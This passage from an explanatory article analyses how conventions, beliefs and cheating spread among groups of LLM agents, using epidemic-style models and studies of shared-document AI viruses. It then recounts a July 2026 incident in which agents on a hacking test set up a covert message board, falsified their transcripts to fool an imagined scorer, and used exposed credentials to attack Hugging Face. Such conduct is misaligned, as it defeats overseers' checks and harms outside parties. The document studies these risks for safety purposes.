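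An attacker might not need that many agents. Each agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a few agents that post far more than the others can look like a majority.

### How a convention forms

In those simulations, each agent could see what everyone else thought. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that agents can also agree without seeing the whole group. In its "naming game", a program repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Both agents chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games, but its prompt never mentioned a wider group or offered a reward for group-wide agreement. Groups agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds with three of the four models tested, but took longer with the oldest, Llama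 2.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference between them at first. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third game, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

The preference came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, and then Q when its partner chose M, chose M in the next game 84.8% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout the same history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents then met M more often in successful games, which made them even more likely to use it. The preference appears only after an agent has played, so a test on a fresh agent can't detect it.

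Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. After a group had agreed on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. It ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama 2. The Llama 3 figure isn't strictly comparable with those for the other models, because its agents played in a larger group and remembered only three games. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

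Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have read about such games during training and reproduced the known result. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. They also pointed out that the game's rules favour agreement.

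In a *Reply* to that paper, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) noted that the models played as if they had only one partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. Nor would familiarity with the game explain why a fair choice became biased or why a few committed agents could reverse it. This is a good answer on bias and reversals, though it can't rule out some influence from training data. For anyone running a group of agents, the source of the behaviour matters less than the fact that tests on one agent don't predict it.

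### Why the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They tested four models on pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". To avoid querying a model millions of times, they recorded its probability of choosing each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five games, then used these probabilities to run the simulations. In checks, the simulations closely matched groups of live models.

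In tests with 24 agents and 11 pairs of words, playing in a group changed the models' preferences in three ways. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, some developed a preference where single agents had none, and some reversed the original preference. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

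Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but 60% of groups of three settled on "African". The share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck usually wins, but in a large group luck averages out and the model's slight lean decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. City St George's, the university where two of the researchers work, concluded that developers should test groups of many sizes, since behaviour can change as a group grows.

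However, larger groups don't always agree more easily. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), each agent saw every other agent's choice, and groups above a certain size didn't reach agreement. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* puts the limit at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000. Flint and colleagues attribute their different results to what agents can see, since their own agents learned from only one partner at a time.

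### From opinions to conduct

Choosing a letter or a political label is very different from doing harm. The choice has no downside for the agent, and the goal of the naming game is to agree. An agent that says "M" because its partners do may still refuse to delete a user's files. The researchers also use "misalignment" more broadly than usual. By De Marzo and colleagues' definition, a group that leans towards coffee but settles on tea is misaligned. Flint and colleagues state that they measure a gap between what agents prefer and what their group does, rather than a departure from human values.

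An agent can see what others chose when deciding how to act, as well as when choosing which opinion to support. For example, an agent deciding whether to skip a safety check may see that most other agents skipped it. ScienceAlert gives the milder example of programming agents that keep choosing an inefficient design because it is already common in the code.

This reply is reasonable, but the model of majority and bias limits how widely it applies. If safety training gives agents a strong bias against an act, the formula predicts that a group will return to refusing it, as the Gemma agents returned to renewable energy. Bad norms should be most likely where agents have only a weak preference, for example over whether a routine change needs a user's approval. This is an inference from the formula, since none of these studies measured β and h for harmful acts. Copying misconduct may also work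 differently from following a majority. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat led most agents on some models to cheat.

Studies of agents' behaviour show that groups can act worse than their instructions suggest, but they don't isolate conformity as the cause. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sellers that posted prices and exchanged messages for ten rounds. Their instructions didn't mention coordinating. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions. This happened in none of the five runs where sellers were advised to value long-term returns, but in three when a patient, reward-seeking personality was added. The sellers had a financial reason to keep prices up, so they may not have been conforming. Anthropic also reports that teams of agents found less ethical but more effective solutions, which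 could reflect pressure to get results rather than conformity.

Huang and colleagues' experiments on group decisions are more relevant. Agents discussed a question over several rounds, and the majority's view tended to prevail even when the moderator initially opposed it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent that had to decide on behalf of a group became less accurate as more of the others argued for a wrong answer. A bad majority can therefore affect what a group decides, but neither study shows agents adopting a harmful practice and keeping it.

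### Agents that ignore one another

Agents that conform in a simulation may not conform on a busy social network. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for conformity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, with more than two million registered accounts. The study compared what agents wrote before and after contact with others, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning.

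Agents did not learn from votes. The researchers divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten moved towards the previous group's most popular posts and away from its least popular ones. The result was no different from the result after shuffling the scores at random. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on an agent's writing either. Its next 20 posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

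*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found more influence. Agents posted more after getting many upvotes, adopted the customs of particular communities, and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a discussion were followed by more conflict in later replies, although agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped replying. A divisive topic could cause both the early hostility and the later conflict, so this is weaker evidence of influence than an experiment would provide.

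The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about, which can stay the same while their manners change. An agent replying in a hostile discussion has the hostile posts in its context, but it may not have them when it writes its next post. In the simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, every agent saw the whole group's opinions each time it made a choice. On Moltbook, an agent sees only a small part of what others write, and little of that may still be in its context when it posts again.

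## When does a bad behaviour spread, and when does it die out?

A group of agents can misbehave often even if each agent almost never misbehaves on its own. Wu and colleagues explain this using a model from epidemiology with three processes. Accidental mutation happens when an agent does something prohibited during ordinary work without having read another agent's example. The agent's behaviour changes during the session, but its weights stay the same. Contagion happens when other agents read about the behaviour and copy it. Recovery happens when an affected agent notices the problem and stops, or when someone resets or isolates it.

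Recovery doesn't make an agent immune. An agent that has returned to normal can read the same bad example again and adopt it.

Wu and colleagues' tests with inherited work suggested that a developer can make agents very unlikely to start misbehaving on their own without making them any less likely to copy others' misbehaviour.

### Rare seeds in a large system

The chance that a bad behaviour appears at all grows with the number of opportunities. If each of M sessions has a probability p of producing a seed, and the sessions are independent, then

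P(at least one seed) = 1 − (1 − p)^M

If a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a seed, the chance of at least one seed on a given day is about 63%. A test of the same agents over 100 sessions would have a 99% chance of finding no seeds.

Real sessions are not fully independent, because agents often share a model and a task. In an extreme version of the example, all 10,000 sessions in a day work on the same task, one task in 1,000 has a faulty test, and the fault makes one agent in ten cheat. The average risk per session is still one in 10,000, but the company would see no seeds on 99.9% of days and about 1,000 on each of the others.

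### From one seed to an outbreak

What happens after a seed appears depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further agents that one affected agent causes to adopt the behaviour:

R = readers per affected agent × chance that each reader adopts

Suppose six agents read each affected agent's work. The table shows how strongly the behaviour's spread depends on the chance that each reader adopts it. These numbers are also invented.

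| Chance that a reader adopts | R | Chance that the spread from one seed dies out | Average outbreak, including the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.72 | 100% | 3.6 agents |
| 16% | 0.96 | 100% | 25 agents |
| 20% | 1.2 | 63% | No limit |
| 30% | 1.8 | 19% | No limit |

When R is below 1, each generation of affected agents is on average smaller than the last. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit, because the calculation assumes an endless supply of new readers.

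Even then, an outbreak can end early by luck. With 30% adoption, there is a 12% chance that none of the first six readers adopts the behaviour. To include later failures, let q be the probability that the spread from one agent eventually dies out. Each of the six readers must either not adopt, or adopt and start a branch that itself dies out, so

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁶

The smallest solution is about 0.19.

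With 30% adoption, the company in the example has about a 56% chance each day of a seed that starts a growing outbreak. Halving the rate at which seeds appear would reduce that chance to 33%. Halving the adoption rate instead would reduce R to 0.9, and every outbreak would die out after reaching ten agents on average. This is why Wu and colleagues argue that preventing first deviations is not enough.

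Faster recovery lowers R because an agent reaches fewer readers while it is affected. An agent that shares its work with two new readers an hour reaches six if it stays affected for three hours, but only two if someone resets it after one hour.

When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested mind viruses, about half of the meetings between a carrier and a new agent produced a new carrier. These viruses would therefore tend to spread if each carrier met more than two new agents, because each would then produce more than one new carrier on average. The chance of transmission can change as a virus spreads, because agents reword what they pass on.

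When a group's agents run on different models, testing each model separately can miss an outbreak. Suppose an affected agent on model A converts an average of four agents on model B and none on A, while an affected agent on B converts an average of 0.5 agents on A and none on B. Tests with a single model would find no spread. But in a mixed group, one affected A agent leads to four affected B agents, which lead to two affected A agents, so the numbers double every two steps. Wu and colleagues put the average number of conversions for each pair of models in a matrix and take its largest eigenvalue as R, which here is √2, or about 1.4.

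### Shared files and boards

These calculations assume that affected agents spread the behaviour independently of one another and that their readers haven't already encountered it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that conditions must stay roughly constant. It points out that real systems break these assumptions because agents share services and login details, their number is limited, and defenders react.

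When agents share a message board, how far a bad behaviour spreads depends partly on how many of them read it. If only seven agents use the board, the outbreak can't grow beyond those seven, however many others each affected agent converts at the start, because their posts reach largely the same readers. On a board with 1,000 readers, a single post would convert five agents on average even if only 0.5% of readers adopted the behaviour. Resetting the agent that wrote the post doesn't stop the spread, because the post stays on the board.

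*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured R in a simulation where bad content spread through shared documents. Users asked their assistants to read and write ordinary documents for one another, and the assistants had no other contact. The researchers planted documents containing instructions for an assistant to remember something false or harmful and pass it on. Whenever an assistant sent a document to a certain online service, the service restored the full wording of these instructions. In a real attack, the attacker would run this service.

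In the largest version, each run had 30 assistants and three planted documents. The average number of others affected by each assistant that was itself affected in the first 15 time steps ranged from 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.1 for Kimi K2.6. For assistants affected in the next 15 steps, the average was between 0.4 and 0.9, because fewer unaffected assistants remained. These are rough estimates based on 19 to 30 early cases per model. One Kimi assistant affected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early average would be about 1.4.

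The content also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed it to no others, while the 20% that passed it on most caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a document written at step 5 was still affecting new readers 41 steps later. Fourteen assistants picked up the content directly from it. Counting those they affected in turn, the document led to 22 of the run's 30 cases. In another run, content from one planted document stopped spreading for 23 steps, then reached five more assistants because the affected documents were still in use.

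Outbreaks are rarer but more sudden when some agents have many more readers than others. If, in the example with 30% adoption, one agent in six had 36 readers and the rest had none, the average would still be six readers and R would still be 1.8, but the chance that the spread from one seed dies out would rise from 19% to about 88%. A company could therefore see many bad behaviours disappear by themselves and wrongly conclude that its system was safe.

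### When one source is not enough

So far we have assumed that a reader has the same chance of adopting the behaviour from each affected agent it meets. But for some behaviours, an agent ignores one source and follows only when there are several. Sociologists call this complex contagion, and they call it simple contagion when one source is enough.

Which networks are most at risk depends on whether an agent can pick up the behaviour from one source (simple contagion) or needs several (complex contagion). In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another, so several affected agents can easily share a neighbour and persuade it together. Random links reach distant parts of the network, but the agent at the far end may see only one source. Complex contagion can therefore spread further in clustered networks. Simple contagion tends to spread better with random links,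 because affected agents have fewer neighbours in common and so reach more new agents.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured how many peers must accept a claim before an agent accepts it too. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. The model had to answer "ADOPT" or "DECLINE", and they recorded the probability of each answer.

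As more peers accepted a claim, the probability of adoption followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, rising steeply around a threshold and then levelling off. The threshold depended on the claim and on who supported it. The model became more likely than not to accept a plausible temperature when about three professional meteorologists supported it, but it needed more than nine supporters if they were known for spreading rumours. Agents instructed to be highly sceptical never adopted a claim, while agents instructed to be trusting and socially attuned accepted even implausible claims from a single peer.

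The researchers then simulated groups of 30 agents, each with six neighbours on average. About 12% of the agents believed the claim at the start. On average, 67% ended up believing it in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. With another small model, Mistral-7B, the figures were 83% and 65%. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose a temperature near the point where the claim could either spread or die out. The shape of the network would matter less for very plausible or very implausible claims.

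They also tested whether a belief would last without the pressure that had established it. They gradually raised the share of permanent believers, agents whose belief was fixed, from zero to 40% and then lowered it to zero. Groups that had reached agreement kept it after the permanent believers were gone. This is hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history as well as on current conditions. It was strongest for the least plausible claim, which needed the most pressure to establish but was no easier to remove. Groups in the majority-opinion simulations also sometimes kept a position after the stubborn agents that had caused it left.

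The prompts may have produced part of these results. The standard instructions described the agent as someone who tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, which is close to telling it to adopt the claim at a threshold. Once an agent had adopted the claim, the researchers reminded it in the prompt that it believed the claim and asked whether to maintain or abandon that belief. A deployed agent whose context has been wiped would get no such reminder unless the belief was in its notes. The study also used only small models that gave one-word answers.

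### Cheating looks more like simple contagion

Vaid's experiments with coding agents suggest that one source is often enough for a cheat to spread, since the first accepted cheat caused most of the increase in cheating. A cheat didn't have to be accepted to spread, though. When agents saw unlabelled work from six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and nobody posted a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated.

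The network results weakly support the same conclusion. Cheating spread slightly further in random networks than in clustered ones, but the difference could be due to chance. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite pattern for beliefs.

Cheats and beliefs may spread differently because an agent can run a colleague's code and see that the test passes, after which a second example adds little. It can't check a claim about tomorrow's temperature, so each additional peer who makes the same claim is more evidence. No study has tested this explanation by comparing a cheat and an unverifiable claim on the same model and network.

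Multiplying the six neighbours of each agent in Vaid's networks by the 44% of agents that cheated when at least one neighbour had gives an unreliable estimate of R, about 2.6. Some of those agents had several cheating neighbours, and agents read their neighbours' work again in every round. Some agents also cheated without having read another agent's cheat. In the first round after the planted cheat, at most six of the 191 agents under test in each network (about 3%) could have read it, yet 11% cheated, so most of these early cheats must have had another cause. Vaid suggests that one cause may have been seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test.

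### Cheats in competition with honest work

In a chain of coding agents, a cheat also competes with honest solutions for a place among the examples that the next agent reads. Hu and colleagues worked out when the cheat wins. In their model, each agent reads k solutions that passed the tests, picked at random from the previous agent's work. If x is the share of cheats among the passing solutions, and x is small, then

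next x ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) · x

Here θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u₀ is the chance that it passes the tests when it has seen none. The formula assumes that agents never cheat without an example. When cheats are rare, an agent sees one with probability of about kx, so it cheats with probability of about kxθ₁. Dividing by u₀ gives the share of cheats among the solutions that pass, which are the only ones the next agent can see.

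kθ₁/u₀ is the propagation factor. Like R, it has a threshold at 1, but it describes the growth of a share rather than a number of agents. Suppose k is 5 and θ₁ is 10%. If agents solve 80% of their tasks honestly, the factor is about 0.6, and the cheat fades. If harder tasks cut that to 20%, the factor is 2.5, and the cheat spreads. The agents are no more willing to cheat in the second case, but fewer honest solutions dilute the cheats.

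A growth factor below 1 guarantees that cheating will decline only when cheats are rare. If several cheats persuade an agent much more effectively than one does, cheating that would die out after starting with a few agents can still spread if it starts with more. The reproduction number, R, has the same limitation when contagion is complex, meaning that agents tend to adopt a behaviour only after seeing it in several others.

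A cheat that tends to spread can still die out by chance if each agent makes only a few attempts. If each attempt has the same probability T of producing a cheat, an agent that makes B attempts produces none with probability (1 − T)^B. When T is 5%, this probability is 36% for 20 attempts but only 0.03% for 160. Hu and colleagues proved that, with enough attempts, cheats are very likely to persist through any chosen number of later agents. The proof requires that the expected share of cheats grows while it is below a certain level and stays above that level once it gets there.

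They then estimated the factor from real agents with k set to 5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, it was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheating example included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it didn't. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. Consistent with these estimates, cheating in the chains grew only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, as justifications became common.

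Hu and colleagues also tested the theory by mixing ready-made honest solutions into the work that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed on. They calculated that the cheat should stop growing once these solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The cheat spread when none were added, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that honest work limits a cheat's spread, although it comes from one model, one cheat and three chains per condition.

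The theory also shows how selective a code reviewer must be to make cheating die out. If only approved work reaches the next agent, review multiplies the propagation factor by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for cheats to its approval rate for other passing work. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, the reviewer would have to approve cheats less than 29% as often as other passing work. The calculation doesn't apply if agents can still read rejected cheats, as they could in Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer.

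### Which numbers researchers have measured

Researchers have measured most parts of the theory somewhere, but not all of them together in a deployed system.

| Quantity | Measured | Unknown or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a seed | 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and no sentence about acceptance (Vaid) | The rate in everyday work, which may be too low for small tests to detect |
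| Exposure | 18% to 55% of an unaffected assistant's reads were of affected documents, depending on the model (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) | Who reads what outside simulations, where researchers don't set the schedule |
| Adoption after exposure | 69% to 100% in the same simulations | The rate for content that nobody has designed to spread |
| Recovery | No measurable loss of the planted content from memory over 15 time steps | How often agents correct themselves, and how quickly operators notice |

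Wu and colleagues say that their study doesn't measure contact rates, recovery or R. They did show that agents could have contact that nobody intended. They started two separate copies of the default environment for mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, and one copy could read fresh data from the other over a shared network. No models took part and the researchers supplied the address, so the test shows that a path existed but not that agents would find or use it.

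An estimate of R can depend mainly on assumed values. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes a self-propagating attack on agents, projects an R of 21 to 32, more than ten times the values measured in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The projection uses measured success rates for the attack but assumes that every agent has five active contacts per cycle and that only 5% of affected agents recover per cycle. If half recovered per cycle, the same formula would give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4.

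## What has happened outside controlled experiments?

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running a routine test of its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to see what the models could do. The incident had no control group, but the first bad act came from the agents rather than from a researcher.

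There are two detailed accounts, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

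### An impossible task and a shared folder

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". The test's developers made some tasks impossible by mistake, because the flaw gives no access to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its internal tests. On July 7 the company began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

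The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. The service let each agent see traces of what others had fetched and create folders that others could see.

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, was searching this service for a way to cheat. About seven hours after discovering that it could create folders, it concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed the other agents by then, so it asked for ideas in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

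A second agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board about ten hours after it began. It asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes, received them, and decided that it didn't need to repeat an inspection PHASEONE10841 had already done.

PHASEONE10841 also warned its successor about the scoring. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that another model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag.

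The successor therefore tried to fool a check that didn't exist. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

PHASEONE10841 also started the interest in Hugging Face. On July 9 it learned that the site hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and it asked the board for login details. The next day another agent found and posted working credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Early on July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in.

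The successor also joined and assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in their tasks, which would have let them swap in easier versions of those programs. They found none, and the successor seemed to stop pursuing the idea, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

By then the agents had got deep into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

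The agents' activity rose and fell like cases in an epidemic, but part of the rise came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. Activity fell mostly because runs ended, not because agents changed their behaviour.

### What the agents took from one another

Some of the copying is easy to trace. At first, agents posted everything in one long list, which became hard to read. On July 9 one agent created a folder as its mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Eight hours after that, an agent looked at a third mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made one for itself. This is the earliest case in which Wijk and colleagues could show that an agent had copied the idea rather than thought of it independently. They needed the agents' reasoning to show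 this, because in a list of folders all of these mailboxes would have looked like one spreading custom.

Tools for tampering with transcripts spread much faster. Agents wanted to falsify their transcripts to fool the check they imagined. At least three seem to have managed this on a small scale without other agents copying them. One apparently crashed its own run within seconds, and the other two don't seem to have posted code that others could easily use. Then a fourth agent posted its code for others to reuse. By the end of July 9, at least 30 agents had altered their own transcripts, and the total eventually reached at least 96, about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined. The alterations they found were small tests, though more thorough ones would have been harder to spot.

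The order of these events is slightly uncertain because the investigators had to reconstruct the times. But the pattern fits the experiments on coding agents, where working code from a colleague had a much larger effect than a message saying that a colleague had cheated.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access to it. The later agents relied on this material, so the two groups can't simply have had the same idea independently.

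Agents may have picked up false beliefs as well as tools. PHASEONE10841 described the strict scorer to its successor as an established fact. Other agents could have made the same mistake by reading the paper themselves, so it's unclear how many picked up the belief from the board.

This mistake helped to produce some of the strangest behaviour in the incident. Agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had already seen their flag, because they assumed that the scorer would find it in their transcript and fail them. Other agents then recruited the "poisoned" agents for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. For example, a recruit might try to crash the program it was supposed to hack, to see whether a modified copy would replace the original.

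One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and reasoned, "We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". KAM1196A reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have done so, though the investigators aren't certain.

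The volunteers expected to fail, so a wish to cheat on their own tasks doesn't easily explain these experiments. This makes the experiments better evidence of peer influence than the attack itself, which many agents hoped would help them. Still, the volunteers often thought they were giving up very little. Another volunteer concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If OpenAI really didn't check how agents got their flags, a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

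Some agents put their own task first. One agent came up with one of these experiments, in which a hidden program would report on the scorer after the agent that wrote it had finished. It set up such a program itself, but deleted it minutes before submitting its work because the risk of failing seemed too high.

### How many would have joined anyway?

According to the investigation, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it, some only briefly. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and then rose within hours.

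Agents usually found the board because they were stuck and already looking for a way to cheat, as Anderson pointed out, so the 90% figure doesn't show that the board turned that share of ordinary agents into attackers. OpenAI's figures support Anderson's point. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The agents on the board were therefore very different from the tens of thousands that never posted there.

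To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' attempts in private data | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
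| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

Nearly all the agents thought that the attack might help them get a passing score, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This is good evidence that most agents did not get their basic goal from the board, but it is weak evidence about where they got the plan. An agent could have wanted to know about the scorer for its own reasons and still have learned from the board to look at Hugging Face. Some agents believed that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, and the investigators never found out why some thought Hugging Face's systems were connected to their tasks.

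The labels have other weaknesses. The 100 agents weren't a random sample, since they all joined when the attack was already growing fast, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They also had no label for agents that joined because everyone else had.

Agents had turned to Hugging Face before without any known prompting from others. During a training run on May 13, an agent couldn't find a file it needed, guessed that Hugging Face might have it, and used a stranger's exposed credentials to search there. OpenAI doesn't mention any other agent suggesting this. However, the agent was looking for one missing file and didn't break into Hugging Face's servers.

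About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model will often try the same way around an obstacle, and they may also understand one another unusually easily. Messages on the board were so short and full of codes that outsiders could hardly read them, but agents new to the board often seemed to understand them at once.

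The board gave the agents a target and the means to attack it, though it probably didn't make them want to cheat. One agent suggested looking for credentials, another found them, and others worked out how to get further into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the 700 agents could hardly have done all this alone, so many of them learned from their peers how to attack Hugging Face.

### "Peers doing it"

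Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was wrong, or at least that nobody had authorised it. They found no agent that had decided that hacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the task.

Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the coding experiments in which agents treated a colleague's accepted cheat as permission, except that here nobody in authority had accepted the peers' behaviour. The agent also cited the impossibility of the task, so we can't tell whether it would have stopped if its peers hadn't been attacking outside systems.

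A few agents held back. One decided that a peer's activity was malicious and took no part in it. Another found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to because of what the investigators paraphrased as "huge ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials.

Peers could also discourage misconduct. One agent discovered that it could send email from a system the group had broken into. It considered using this to ask the owner of a restricted dataset for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get around security. The first agent dropped the idea, noting, "Clear VETO, do not email." The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

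Agents treated the message board as an authority on what they were allowed to do. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One that came across an exposed private key posted a warning on the board instead.

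### Trained to work together

OpenAI thinks the way it trains its models is part of the explanation. It teaches them to split up large tasks, with one agent starting several others and exchanging information with them through an official tool. In that setting, an agent should usually trust messages from other agents and do the work they assign. OpenAI believes its models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off and the agents were supposed to be independent.

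Agents began leaving notes for each other during training, well before the attack. On May 12 an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in the shared software service asking for it. The next day other agents found notes like this one and started writing their own. By May 26 agents had used information from the notes to help reach the internet.

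Training then rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

OpenAI could have reacted earlier. Its staff noticed the message board on June 27, after a security alert, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, the company replaced the shared service, erasing the old messages. The agents used a different method to start a new board within three days of the replacement going into use.

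The new board is some of the best evidence from outside an experiment that interactions between agents can change a model's weights. The research model was trained while the old board existed. After the messages were gone, new agents running on that model again looked for peers and found a way to reach them. However, the agent that left the first note in May had no earlier board to learn from. A persistent model with a shared service and an impossible task might invent a board again without having learned to do so from the old one. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the collaboration tool or without the notes.

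If OpenAI is right, its training explains why the agents were so willing to listen to one another, and the messages explain what they then did. This account also fits the deference of agents like KAM1196A better than the idea that arguments persuaded them. An agent that has learned to accept work from a coordinator may treat a stranger's request on a message board as an instruction. It would then be obeying its peers without necessarily sharing their goals.

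Anderson considers this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that models learn to seek allies because allies help with almost any goal. A developer can change one kind of training more easily than remove a strategy that many kinds of training reward.

### How reliable is the investigation?

The most informative follow-up would give the same model the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it because they had no access to the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

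The investigation also covered only the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. That leaves out the training runs in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. How the behaviour arose in training was outside its scope, so outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that.

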